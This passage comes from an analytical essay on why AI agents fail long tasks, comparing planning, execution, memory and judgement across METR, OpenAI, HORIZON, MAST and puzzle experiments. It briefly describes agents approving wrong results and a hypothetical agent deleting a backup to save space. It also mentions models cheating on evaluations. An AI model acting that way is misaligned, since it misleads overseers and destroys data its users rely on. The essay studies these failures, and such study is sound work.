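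Training on whole tasks also gets harder as the tasks get longer. A single pass or fail at the end of an eight-hour attempt gives little information about which of several hundred choices mattered, and a developer who waits for each round of attempts to finish gets only three rounds a day. Even if the method works, decomposition could still be the bottleneck. Agents could be failing because of weak subgoals, and training on whole tasks could be the best way to improve those subgoals. The method's success would mainly be evidence against building planners by hand.

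### Designing evaluations and scoring arguments

METR tested judgement more directly in its November 2026 update. Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. Two of the new tasks come from AI research, where nobody can tell right away whether a decision was right.

In one, the models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, the researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used similar material in September, when it included a dataset of rated conceptual arguments among the five tasks it gave to Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

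Designing an evaluation requires choices like those that hold back long projects. A designer has to decide what is worth measuring, foresee how a model might cheat and guess whether the results will still be informative in a year. An automatic test can show that the evaluation's code runs, but not that anyone would learn from the results.

Even so, a score of zero is hard to interpret without knowing how often capable outsiders would succeed at the same assignment. METR's staff specialize in designing evaluations, and most software engineers might produce nothing they could use either. Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on these design tasks, while models a year ago were clearly below it. That is hard to reconcile with a score of zero, unless a design can clear the bar without being useful. Either way, poor judgement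 doesn't look like a fixed limit, though Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

The results on philosophical arguments are easier to interpret in one respect, because people did the same task and did it better than the models. Scoring an argument is also quick and requires no list of subgoals, so the models can't have done worse because they lost their place in a long plan.

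### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

These tests are artificial, whereas OpenAI has measured how agents do on work its own researchers delegate. The figures come from the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". As EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports, the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention roughly doubled for shorter tasks and nearly tripled for longer ones:

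| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Task length matters here, but less than Ord's half-life model predicts. The model would give a success rate of about 21% on the longer band in October (46% squared), but agents reached 35%.

The type of work made a bigger difference. OpenAI estimates that agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, but only 25% of assignments to write inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in TechRadar, reports the same contrast. The two kinds of work may differ in length, but if every doubling of length lowered the odds of success as much as the step between October's two bands did, the inference tasks would have to be about 40 times as long as the monitoring tasks to explain the gap.

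If monitoring and writing inference code are even roughly similar in length, the contrast between them supports the view that a task's content matters more than its length. Monitoring can go on for hours, but it consists of many similar checks, such as whether the run has crashed or the error is still falling. If long stretches of work inevitably made agents lose their place or slip, they should do badly at monitoring, but they do well. Inference code has to be fast as well as correct, and a single poor decision about how to share memory among many users' requests can make it fail.

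That last example could equally be a decomposition problem. If a change to the memory layout breaks the part that schedules requests, the subgoals interfere with each other, as they do in Rubik's Cube. The 25% doesn't show whether agents were unable to write the code or divided the work in the wrong place.

Researchers also choose what to delegate, so these tasks are not a random sample of research. They may keep the work they expect an agent to fail at, which raises the success rate. They also delegate harder tasks as agents improve, which hides some of the improvement. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 40% to 70% on routine tasks and from 5% to 25% on hard ones, while the share of delegated tasks that are hard grows from 10% to 50%. Overall success then rises from 36.5% to 47.5%, but it would have reached 65.5% if the mix of tasks had stayed the same. Researchers' choices could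 also distort the comparison between types of work, if they delegate all their monitoring but only the inference problems they have already failed to solve.

An earlier edition, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) from September, describes the method in more detail. Another AI agent classified each attempt as a success or a failure, and the researchers left out attempts whose outcome was uncertain. If the November figures rely on the same method, they probably miss much of the work that depends on judgement, since its outcome is often uncertain for a long time. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data involved at least one human intervention, but the count doesn't show whether the person supplied a forgotten fact, a new subgoal or a better decision.

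High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. This could mean that researchers don't trust agents with such choices. But planning would be a small fraction of the text even if agents did all of it, because a decision about what to work on next may take a paragraph, while the resulting code takes thousands of lines.

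Real work seems harder for agents than benchmark tasks of the same length. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to score them. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data. Part of that gap may come from tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam also addresses. If 15% of delegated tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall.

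### Is judgement part of decomposition?

Defenders of the decomposition view reply that deciding which subproblem is worth attacking is part of choosing subgoals. On this reading, Mythos 5 was in effect working towards the wrong subgoal when it focused on the wrong measures of success, and the choice between an overnight switch and a month of parallel running is a choice between two decompositions of the same migration. Poor judgement would then be a failure of decomposition at a higher level.

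The reply is right about many open-ended tasks, but it stretches the idea of decomposition. Choosing subgoals involves thinking of possible ones and judging which are good, and a model may be able to do the first and not the second. The example of the philosophical arguments suggests that a model can judge poorly even when there is nothing to divide up. That weakness need not count as a failure of decomposition, although it could well cause bad decompositions. It is unclear how far a weakness at scoring philosophy carries over to choosing a migration strategy. The reply also doesn't cover steps that are hard to carry out, since an agent that can't write the query will fail however good the subgoal is.

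An experiment could separate these cases. An engineer stops a failing run just before the agent commits to a subgoal, samples several alternatives from the model, and adds one from an expert. The model then chooses from the list in a fresh context with all the relevant information. If it never proposed anything like the expert's subgoal but now picks it, the problem was generating the right subgoal, and better decomposition should help. If the model passes over a good option on the list, its judgement is at fault, and longer or tidier plans won't help. If it picks a good subgoal but still can't reach it as a separate short task, the step is too hard.

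The engineer also needs to know which option is good, and experts may disagree. One solution is to restore the saved state, continue from it several times with each option, and compare the results. This is practical when a run takes an afternoon, but for a choice like the overnight switch, each comparison would take at least a month. That delay is also why models get so little training on such choices.

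## What studies of failed runs show

Rerunning an agent from a saved state is expensive, so researchers more often read the trajectories of failed runs and label what went wrong. Wang and colleagues did this on a large scale in April 2026 with their HORIZON benchmark. They conclude that planning and memory failures dominate long tasks, and that larger models alone are unlikely to fix them. Their detailed figures support the claim about planning only if planning is defined very broadly, and offer little support for the claims about memory and larger models.

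### How HORIZON works

Wang and colleagues collected short tasks that involved using websites, running operating-system commands, querying databases and moving cubes with two simulated robot arms. They lengthened the operating-system and database tasks in depth, by inserting steps that no agent can skip. For example, the agent might have to make a file read-only and check that this worked before making it writable. They lengthened the web and robot tasks in breadth, by joining separate tasks into one assignment, such as adding a detergent to a wish list and looking up the latest cancelled order.

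GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet failed 1,995 of their 3,132 attempts. A language model then classified each failure using a set of seven labels. Wang and colleagues group these labels into process-level failures, which arise during the run, and design-level failures, which reflect limits of the agent itself.

| Label | Meaning | Level | Also seen in short tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Something changes, or the agent misses that an action failed | Process | Yes |
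| Instruction | The instruction is unclear, or the agent grasps only part of it | Process | Yes |
| Planning error | Bad subgoals, bad order or a wrong action | Process | Yes |
| History error accumulation | An early mistake spreads into later steps | Process | Rarely |
| False assumption | The agent treats a guess as a fact | Design | Yes |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent stops applying something it was told or had learned | Design | Rarely |
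| Memory limitation | Information drops out of the context, or retrieval misses it | Design | Rarely |

To check the labels, two experts independently read the same 40 failures. Their agreement was 0.61 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of cases on which the experts agreed and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share expected by chance. The mix of labels implies chance agreement of roughly 35%. If that is right, the experts disagreed on about 10 of the 40 runs. The judge scored 0.84 against one human annotator, or about four disagreements. It can evidently reproduce a person's reading of a run, but this doesn't show that the person had found why the run failed.

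### How much of it is planning?

The headline figures are 72.5% process-level failures and 27.5% design-level failures. This split does little to help compare the rival explanations, because the process-level group includes planning errors, compounding errors and web pages that fail to load. It also conflicts with the appendix, where design-level failures make up 20.8% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 6.6% of Claude's, or about 15% combined.

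Other figures conflict too. In the operating-system tasks, instruction failures make up 25.9% of the total for both models together, but 23.4% for Claude and at most 17.7% for GPT-5-mini. One caption lists two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its counts match the newer pair. The percentages below are therefore only a rough guide.

| Domain | Success rate | Failed runs | Planning errors | Other common labels |
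|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 24.1% | 582 | 74.9% | Environment 11.3%, memory limitation 6.2% |
| Operating system | 40.3% | 1,282 | 36.7% | Instruction 25.9%, environment 17.3%, memory limitation 15.1% |
| Database | 36.9% | 53 | 79.3% | False assumption 7.5% |
| Robot arms | 42.2% | 78 | 94.9% | |

Planning errors are by far the most common label. They account for 51% of all failures if we add up the figures by domain, and 57% if we add them up by model.

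Some of these failures are clearly decomposition failures. In one database example, a user asks for several statistics about high schools in a Californian county, including enrolment, test scores and the largest school. The agent writes a single query that counts the high-poverty schools and ignores the rest of the request. But the definition of a planning error also includes wrong actions taken under an appropriate plan, such as syntax errors and incorrect command options. This report classes those as execution errors, so the percentages combine execution errors with bad subgoals.

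Another problem with the robot figure is that the model in those tasks only writes a plan. It specifies the complete sequence of movements in advance and the simulator carries it out, so nearly every failure has to be a planning error. The share of planning errors is much lower in the operating-system tasks, where the agent acts and sees the results.

Aghzal, Stein and Yao, in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about web tasks. They assess high-level planning, low-level execution and re-planning separately, and find that execution is the main bottleneck. The two results may be compatible, because the same failure could be classified differently in each study. If an agent means to sort comments by votes but clicks the wrong control, that is an execution error in their scheme but could well be labeled a planning error in HORIZON.

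### Memory, accumulation and length

Memory limitation accounts for about 11% of HORIZON's failures. Forgetting and false assumptions together add only about 3%, so forgetting can hardly be one of the dominant bottlenecks, although Wang and colleagues describe it as one. Error accumulation appears only in the operating-system tasks, at 0.1%, or about one run.

That last figure is not evidence against compounding errors. In the prompt published on their project website, Wang and colleagues instruct the judge to name one primary failure type and the step where the failure first occurs. An accumulation of errors always starts with some other error, so the judge will usually label that error instead. Using one primary type also discards much of the detail in the labeling scheme, which officially allows several labels per run.

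Wang and colleagues mark three failure labels as specific to long tasks, and these cover at most about 15% of failures. The rest are kinds of failure that also occur in short tasks. The mix could still change as tasks get longer. For example, planning errors could occur at every length but become more common in longer tasks. The detailed results can't show whether this happens because they divide failures by domain and model, not by length.

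### Success falls faster than multiplication predicts

HORIZON's success rates are more informative than its labels about what length does. If subtasks failed independently, their success rates would multiply. For the robot arms, Wang and colleagues report these averages over three sets of runs:

| Task length | GPT-5-mini | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Longer | 40.7% | 25.9% |
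| Longer still | 25.9% | 11.1% |
| Longest reported | 7.4% | 3.7% |

If success rates multiplied across subtasks, GPT-5-mini would complete 68% of the longest robot tasks, which combine five subtasks, and Claude would complete 83%. Both figures are far above what either model achieved on much shorter tasks. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/27, which suggests 27 runs at each length, so the exact values are uncertain, but the gap between predicted and actual success rates is much too large to be noise.

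Combining the subtasks must therefore make them harder. In one example, the robot picks up a cube, then tries to grasp another with the same hand without putting the first one down. Either cube would have been easy to pick up by itself, so this looks like a planning failure. But later subtasks may also demand more precision, as stacking a cube requires more than lifting one. In Zhao's arithmetic experiment, models made more errors on the same steps when the task was longer, even though they had no subgoals to choose. The steep fall is evidence against independent errors occurring at a constant rate, but it could result from either bad decomposition or steps that get harder in a longer task.

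Success on web tasks collapses even earlier, though the choice of tasks may exaggerate the drop. Wang and colleagues began with web tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a baseline run, and some of those successes were probably lucky. A task that the model solves 70% of the time may well pass this filter, but the model would solve three such tasks in a row only 34% of the time.

### Would a larger model help?

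Wang and colleagues argue that scaling is unlikely to be enough, partly because the gap between the two models' success rates narrows on long tasks in three of the four domains. But the gap has to narrow when both rates approach zero. The study also can't isolate the effect of size, because it compares one model from each of two companies, and neither was its developer's largest.

The labels give some reason to think that a better model helps. Memory limitation accounts for 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 2.2% of Claude's. On web tasks alone, the shares are 10.6% and 2.0%. So memory limitation, one of the two problems that supposedly need new methods, almost disappeared with a change of model. More of Claude's failures involved the environment (32.5%) or the instructions (16.5%), though planning errors were still the largest group at 46.5%.

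METR's older comparison of GPT-4 and o1 also suggests that the mix of failures depends on the model. Kwa and colleagues gave each failed run exactly one label:

| Failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or tool choice | 4 | 6 |
| Incorrect mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

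Even with such small samples, the fall in repeated actions is unlikely to be due to chance, while the slight rise in poor planning easily could be. "Giving up" includes submitting an answer without checking it, often before the agent has looked at all the code or information it needs.

The two models also ran in different scaffolds. GPT-4's scaffold prompted it for one command at a time. o1's scaffold prompted it for six candidate commands, three of which ignored the current plan to add variety, and ran the one o1 scored highest. An agent that chooses among several candidates is less likely to repeat itself, so the scaffold may account for some of the difference between the models.

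### Looking for the root error

Giving each failed run a single label is more useful if the label identifies the mistake that caused the failure. *AgentDebug*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tries to find that mistake and then test the diagnosis. It classifies errors by where they arise: memory, reflection, planning, action or the surrounding system. The researchers annotated failed runs from household tasks (ALFWorld), general research questions (GAIA) and online shopping (WebShop).

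The debugging framework looks for the root error, then gives the agent corrective feedback to help it recover. It was 17% more accurate than the strongest alternative at locating the step where the error occurred, and 24% more accurate at getting every part of the diagnosis right. The feedback raised task success by 26% in relative terms, so an agent that had solved half its tasks would solve 63%.

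This is better evidence than a label alone, because the diagnosis had to be useful. But a second attempt may succeed by luck, and feedback can help even if it names the wrong cause, so a fair test has to compare diagnosis with other ways of retrying. *AgentDebugX*, which describes a 2026 toolkit of the same kind, reports such a comparison on GAIA. Three self-correction methods repaired between 4 and 6 of 73 failed tasks. The toolkit's method repaired 13 in a single rerun, so diagnosis helped, but the other 60 tasks still failed.

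Finding the right step is also hard. On the Who and When benchmark, where the task is to identify which agent made the decisive error and at which step, the same method was exactly right 28.8% of the time with a small open model. The best single-pass method was right 21.7% of the time.

### Agents that work in teams

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) examines systems in which several agents divide the work, for instance as programmer and tester. It covers 1,642 trajectories from seven frameworks, and the frameworks failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks. Its taxonomy, MAST, sorts 14 failure modes into three groups: faults in system design, poor coordination between agents, and poor checking of results. Human annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.88, and the automated judge agreed with them at 0.77.

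The most common failure mode was repeating steps, at 15.7% of failures, followed by failing to stop when the task called for it (12.4%) and not following the task specification (11.8%). As a group, coordination failures, such as agents withholding information or ignoring input from other agents, made up 32.3%. These failures result from dividing the work, since a team of agents is itself a decomposition of the task.

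MAST has no label for a bad choice of subgoals, so we can't use it to measure how common bad subgoals are. If a manager agent divides the database migration badly, an annotator has to record the consequences instead, perhaps an agent straying from its task or two agents repeating each other's steps. Cemri and colleagues also note that root causes are hard to find. They tested some remedies, and one change to a system's workflow raised success by 9.4%.

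### One failure, several causes

Researchers disagree about which mistake in a run should get the label. Suppose the migration agent leaves the nightly reporting script off its list at step 5, but notices and adds it at step 50. At step 70 it deletes the backup to save disk space. At step 90 a faulty command corrupts the orders, and the agent can't restore them.

*Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) instructs its judge to find the first point where the agent departs from what an ideal agent would do, which is step 5, a planning error that did no harm. *PIVOT* (2026) defines the root cause as the earliest decision where another choice would plausibly have led to success, which is the deletion at step 70. The AgentRx tool in Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* looks for the moment when a run becomes unrecoverable, which is the faulty command at step 90. The study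 of 142 failed runs in *Aegis* (2025) ignores mistakes the agent corrected and labels the first unsuccessful subtask, which again gives step 90.

The same failed run counts as a planning failure under two of these rules and as an execution failure under two others. None of the rules is simply wrong, because either keeping the backup or issuing a correct command would have saved the orders.

The fault may also lie outside the agent. In one of HORIZON's operating-system examples, the terminal stops returning output, even for a command that only prints "test". In a web example, the agent cancels an order as asked but reports this in a sentence when the required answer was the single word "Canceled". Better subgoals would not have prevented either failure.

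### One fault, several labels

Even when two readers agree on the step, they can describe the failure differently. In one of HORIZON's web examples, the agent finds the total of the latest cancelled order, $365.42, but browses video games instead of reporting it. It repeats this until it runs out of steps, and the label is error accumulation. In another example, an agent reads the same total, also leaves for the video games page, then returns to look up the total again. Wang and colleagues attribute this to working memory, though the two agents may well have had the same problem.

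Labeling a failure also doesn't always explain it. In three of the operating-system examples, the agent abruptly switches to counting the files in the /etc directory. Wang and colleagues explain one of these as reasoning that gradually drifted away from the task, but three runs are unlikely to drift to the same irrelevant command by accident. The agents may have been copying something in their prompt, such as a worked example. If so, the fix would be to change the prompt.

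These choices strongly affect how important planning appears. *AgentEval* (2026) reports shares from a manual analysis of 523 trajectories, including 12% for misreading the goal, 8% for missing steps, 5% for steps in the wrong order and 18% for choosing the wrong tool. It counts tool choice as execution, which puts planning at 25%. Counting tool choice as planning, as METR did, would raise the figure to 43%.

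| Study | What counts as planning | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| HORIZON | Bad subgoals, bad order, wrong or malformed actions | 51–57% |
| METR, GPT-4 | Unworkable plan or unsuitable tools | 13% |
| METR, o1 | Unworkable plan or unsuitable tools | 19% |
| *AgentEval* | Misread goal, missing steps, wrong order | 25% |
| *AgentEval*, narrower | Missing steps, wrong order | 13% |

The studies also use different tasks and models, so definitions may not explain all of the variation. But the only share above one half comes from the scheme that counts syntax errors as planning failures. Looping is just as ambiguous. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025), a study of 104 failures, classifies repeating a failed subtask as a planning problem. METR gave repetition its own category, while *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) places it under control flow and has no planning category.

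### Common errors in successful runs

As the invented migration runs showed, the most common fault isn't necessarily the one most worth fixing. Some errors also do no harm, and a study that labels only failed runs can't show this.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports MAST labels for successful runs as well as failed ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, incorrect verification (approving a wrong result) appeared in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones. With Gemini-3-Flash, the figures were 66% and 14%. Incorrect verification is associated with failure in both models, but an agent can make this mistake and still succeed. The difference between failed and successful runs also doesn't measure what better checking would achieve, because hard tasks could produce both more incorrect verification and more failures.

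### Where the studies agree

The studies do agree that agents are bad at noticing when something has gone wrong. In METR's sample, half of o1's failures involved stopping too early, often without checking its work. The three checking failures in MAST make up 23.5% of its recorded failures, and incorrect verification separated failed from successful runs better than any other MAST label. In many of HORIZON's environment failures, the agent continues as if a failed command had worked. Li and Cai, using a different method, found that Qwen3-8B later corrected only 19% of its erroneous steps. Kwa and colleagues report that all the models they tested often had trouble telling whether a solution was correct when they had no clear feedback, such as a set of tests to run.

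Missing information seems to be a less common problem. Memory limitation accounts for about 11% of failures in HORIZON, context loss for 11% in *AgentEval*, and loss of conversation history for 2.8% in MAST. Agents may fail more often because they ignore information they already have. *PIVOT* reports that this was the most common cause of failure, which fits the experiments in which models could recite the facts but not use them.

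Neither finding is specific to decomposition. An agent that compares row counts after each batch can catch a faulty copy command, a batch it forgot or a table missing from its plan. Poor checking therefore makes several kinds of mistake more harmful, regardless of which is most common.

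## What happens when the plan is supplied

Giving an agent a correct plan and seeing whether it still fails is a more direct test than labeling failed runs, because labels can't show what a better plan would have achieved. Researchers have mostly run this test on puzzles and games, where a program can work out the right plan. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the plans they supplied ranged from a general method to a single move.

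### How to read an oracle intervention

In an oracle intervention on planning, the experimenter makes the plan perfect and changes nothing else. The gain is

$$\Delta_{\text{plan}} = S_{\text{plan}} - S_{0}$$

where *S*<sub>0</sub> is the agent's usual success rate and *S*<sub>plan</sub> is its success rate with the plan. In the invented migration runs, this gain was five points. A real experiment with the same result would suggest that planning by itself mattered little, and that the 75% of runs that still failed had another cause.

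Both conclusions can be wrong. The agent may ignore or misread the plan, in which case some of the remaining failures are failures to follow instructions. The plan may also help for reasons other than planning. If an engineer writes "now copy batch 41 of the orders", the agent learns its next subgoal and no longer has to keep track of the 40 batches it has finished. And supplying a plan will help little on a task that requires little planning, even if the model plans badly on other tasks.

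### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known test of this kind uses the Tower of Hanoi. A player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so 8 disks take 255 moves and 10 disks take 1,023.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models of early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on this puzzle and three others. The models had to write out every move without tools. They did well on small puzzles, but began to fail at seven or eight disks and soon solved almost none. Near that point they began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

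The Apple researchers then added the standard method to the prompt. To move *n* disks, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and moves the *n* − 1 disks back on top of it. This is a complete hierarchical decomposition of the puzzle, yet the models still failed at roughly the same number of disks.

The models probably knew the method already. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, describes asking several models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. If they knew the method, supplying it shouldn't help, and their failures must have come from carrying it out.

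Shojaee's team tried to rule out familiarity by repeating the test with Checker Jumping, a less well-known puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap sides. Supplying an algorithm didn't help there either. But that algorithm consists of trying each possible move and going back when stuck, so the model still has to search for the right moves. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well models carry out a known plan.

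Lawsen's main objection was that the models had reached their output limit. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows solutions for 12 or 13 disks. Most models failed well below that number, which Lawsen attributed to their cutting answers short. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues replied that with 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. A model that merely stopped early would have left a correct but unfinished list of moves.

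Lawsen was right about another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. It has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and Shojaee's team later removed those cases. But models also mostly failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. One model made its first error as early as move 4, though it could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. River Crossing offers more choices at each move, so these early errors may well be planning failures, but nobody in the dispute tested the puzzle with a plan supplied.

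Claude 3.7 Sonnet's errors in the Tower of Hanoi support the view that execution fails, because a missing plan can't easily explain them. The model made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. The shortest 12-disk solution begins with the same 1,023 moves that solve the 10-disk puzzle, so if the model was following that solution, it failed on moves it could make in the smaller puzzle. Zhao found the same pattern in arithmetic, where the first steps of a long task were harder than the same steps in a short one.

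### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that leaves the model only execution, by supplying both the plan and the knowledge it needs. The knowledge is a dictionary in the prompt that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. The plan is the one or more words the model receives each turn, whose values it looks up and adds to a running total. For example, if the model receives "apple" (37), "river" (−12) and "chair" (50) in successive turns, the correct answers are 37, 25 and 75.

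In the first experiment, models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families received one word per turn and had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a less than even chance of getting every answer right through turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not fall below 50% until turn 69. A fall to 50% by turn 15 implies an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn, so accuracy must have dropped after the first turn.

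The researchers also tested the parts of the task separately. Models looked up words almost perfectly over long runs, and added pairs of numbers almost perfectly too. Their accuracy slowly declined when they had to add a given number to a running total, and fell faster when they also had to look the number up. Most of the difficulty therefore came from keeping the total up to date while doing something else. Sinha's group calls this an execution problem, but it overlaps with the memory view.

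This experiment shows that a correct plan isn't enough. If the steps depend on a changing total, a model can fail a long task even when it can do each kind of step and never has to choose a subgoal. The experiment can't measure how much a plan helps, because every version includes one.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Accuracy could fall during the task because the context gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the context with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

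If all the earlier answers are correct, any drop in accuracy since turn 1 must come from the longer context. Putting errors into those answers leaves the length about the same, so any further drop must come from the errors. An answer counted as correct if the model added properly to its previous total, even a wrong one, so one early mistake didn't automatically make every later answer wrong.

Both causes mattered. With a clean history, larger models did better at turn 100, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect. But even these models showed self-conditioning, getting worse as the share of errors in their history rose. Sinha's group suggests that this comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of mistakes is likely to contain another.

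Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Earlier mistakes may also have affected them less because their reasoning did not refer back to previous answers.

Other remedies worked less well. Prompting models to check their previous total helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text used up their context window sooner. Hiding all but the latest turns helped considerably, because in this task the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. The migration agent would lose the rule about the payments schema if its earlier turns were hidden.

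A mistake can also persist without making new mistakes more likely. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a 400-step task in which it processed records, flagged duplicates and numbered its answers. In the basic version, the model numbered all 8,000 steps correctly. Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's history at around step 100. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before every later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

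Other added text hurt performance. A block of irrelevant text before each record made the numbering fail in all 20 runs, and so did a list of the codes the model had already seen, which should have helped it find duplicates. When Serval repeated the task's rules before every step, the model made an error with duplicates within 25 steps in every run. An intervention can therefore fail because of the text it adds, even if that text is correct and useful.

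### How long a sum can models do?

In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and measured the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even very large models could not get past six words. Models that reasoned first did far better. The last column below assumes that every step has the same chance of error and that a single error makes the task fail.

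| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

On these figures, a test of single steps would hardly distinguish GPT-5 (99.99%) from Claude 4 Sonnet (99.95%).

These models are now more than a year old. Gemini 3.1 Pro has since solved planning problems with valid plans of several hundred steps, and a system that splits the Tower of Hanoi into single moves has completed more than a million moves without an error. Performance still falls as harder tasks get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for working 3D scenes in which each stage must cause the next in a mechanically valid way. On one type of task, GPT-6 Astra's scores, and those of Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code scaffold, fell at 13 steps to about a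 fifth of their level on short tasks. GPT-6 Astra declined least when it ran in a different scaffold, Codex CLI. These tasks require design as well as execution, so the decline can't be attributed to execution alone.

### One wrong turn at the start

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from HORIZON's) presents the strongest experimental case for planning. Its agent answers questions by moving through a graph of facts. To find the official language of the country where a novelist was born, it might go from the novelist to a city, then to a country, then to a language. The agent can see which links are available, each link always leads to the same place, and every graph contains at least one route to the answer.

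The researchers kept the model fixed, using Llama 3.1 8B for the main diagnosis, and changed only how the agent chose its next link. The single-step method takes the link that looks best now. Beam search keeps the eight most promising partial routes, but still ranks them by how good each step looked when the agent took it. Lookahead simulates two steps ahead before choosing.

Wang's group also identified "myopic traps", which are first links that look attractive but put the answer much further away or out of reach. All the methods performed equally well when the group forced the agent to start with a correct link, and all of them failed when it was forced into a trap. The group concludes that early, short-sighted choices are the main cause of failure on long tasks.

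The forced trap is weaker evidence than it seems because some traps cut the agent off from the answer, which guaranteed failure. The forced correct start is more informative, because it suggests that the differences between the methods arise at the first choice. But the methods could perform equally without performing well, and the paper gives no figures for either intervention. The first choice is also bound to matter a great deal in tasks this short. Most questions in one of the two datasets need one or two links, and those in the other typically need two to four.

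### Lookahead instead of subgoals

The remedy proposed by Wang, Wu and colleagues is a method called FLARE. Before each move, the model suggests up to eight actions and FLARE simulates 16 possible continuations, each up to three steps long. A language model compares the continuations as wholes and scores them. FLARE credits each score to the actions that led there, takes the action with the best average, and starts again from the new position. To decide which continuation to explore next, it picks the action *a* in state *s* with the highest value of

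$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)+1}}$$

Here *Q* is the average score of continuations through that action, *N*(*s*) is the number of visits to the state, and *N*(*s*,*a*) is the number of times FLARE has tried the action there. The first term favours actions that have scored well, and the second favours actions FLARE has rarely tried. The constant *c* sets the balance between them.

| | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
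|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a trap first | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Recovered after first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Beam search chose traps even more often than the single-step method, so considering more options doesn't help if the agent judges them by how good they look at first. FLARE also let a small model match or beat a larger one. On the dataset with the longer questions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 58.1% with FLARE in one scaffold, while GPT-4o scored 58.2% with the single-step method. In a second scaffold, Llama scored 73.9% and GPT-4o scored 68.6%.

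The paper presents this as proof that reasoning is different from planning, but it defines reasoning as always choosing the action with the best immediate score. That definition is contestable, because a model that writes "if I delete the backup now, I can't restore the data later" is reasoning about consequences. One of the paper's own comparisons also counts against the definition. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting succeeded on 77.4% of tasks, compared with 77.8% for an agent with FLARE.

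The accompanying theorem is less decisive than it sounds too. It shows that an agent which always picks the best-looking action can do arbitrarily badly, because someone can design a world in which the reward lies behind the other action. But the same trick works against lookahead, as the paper's appendix shows. If an agent looks *k* steps ahead in a task of *H* steps, a designer can place rewards just out of sight, and the agent misses

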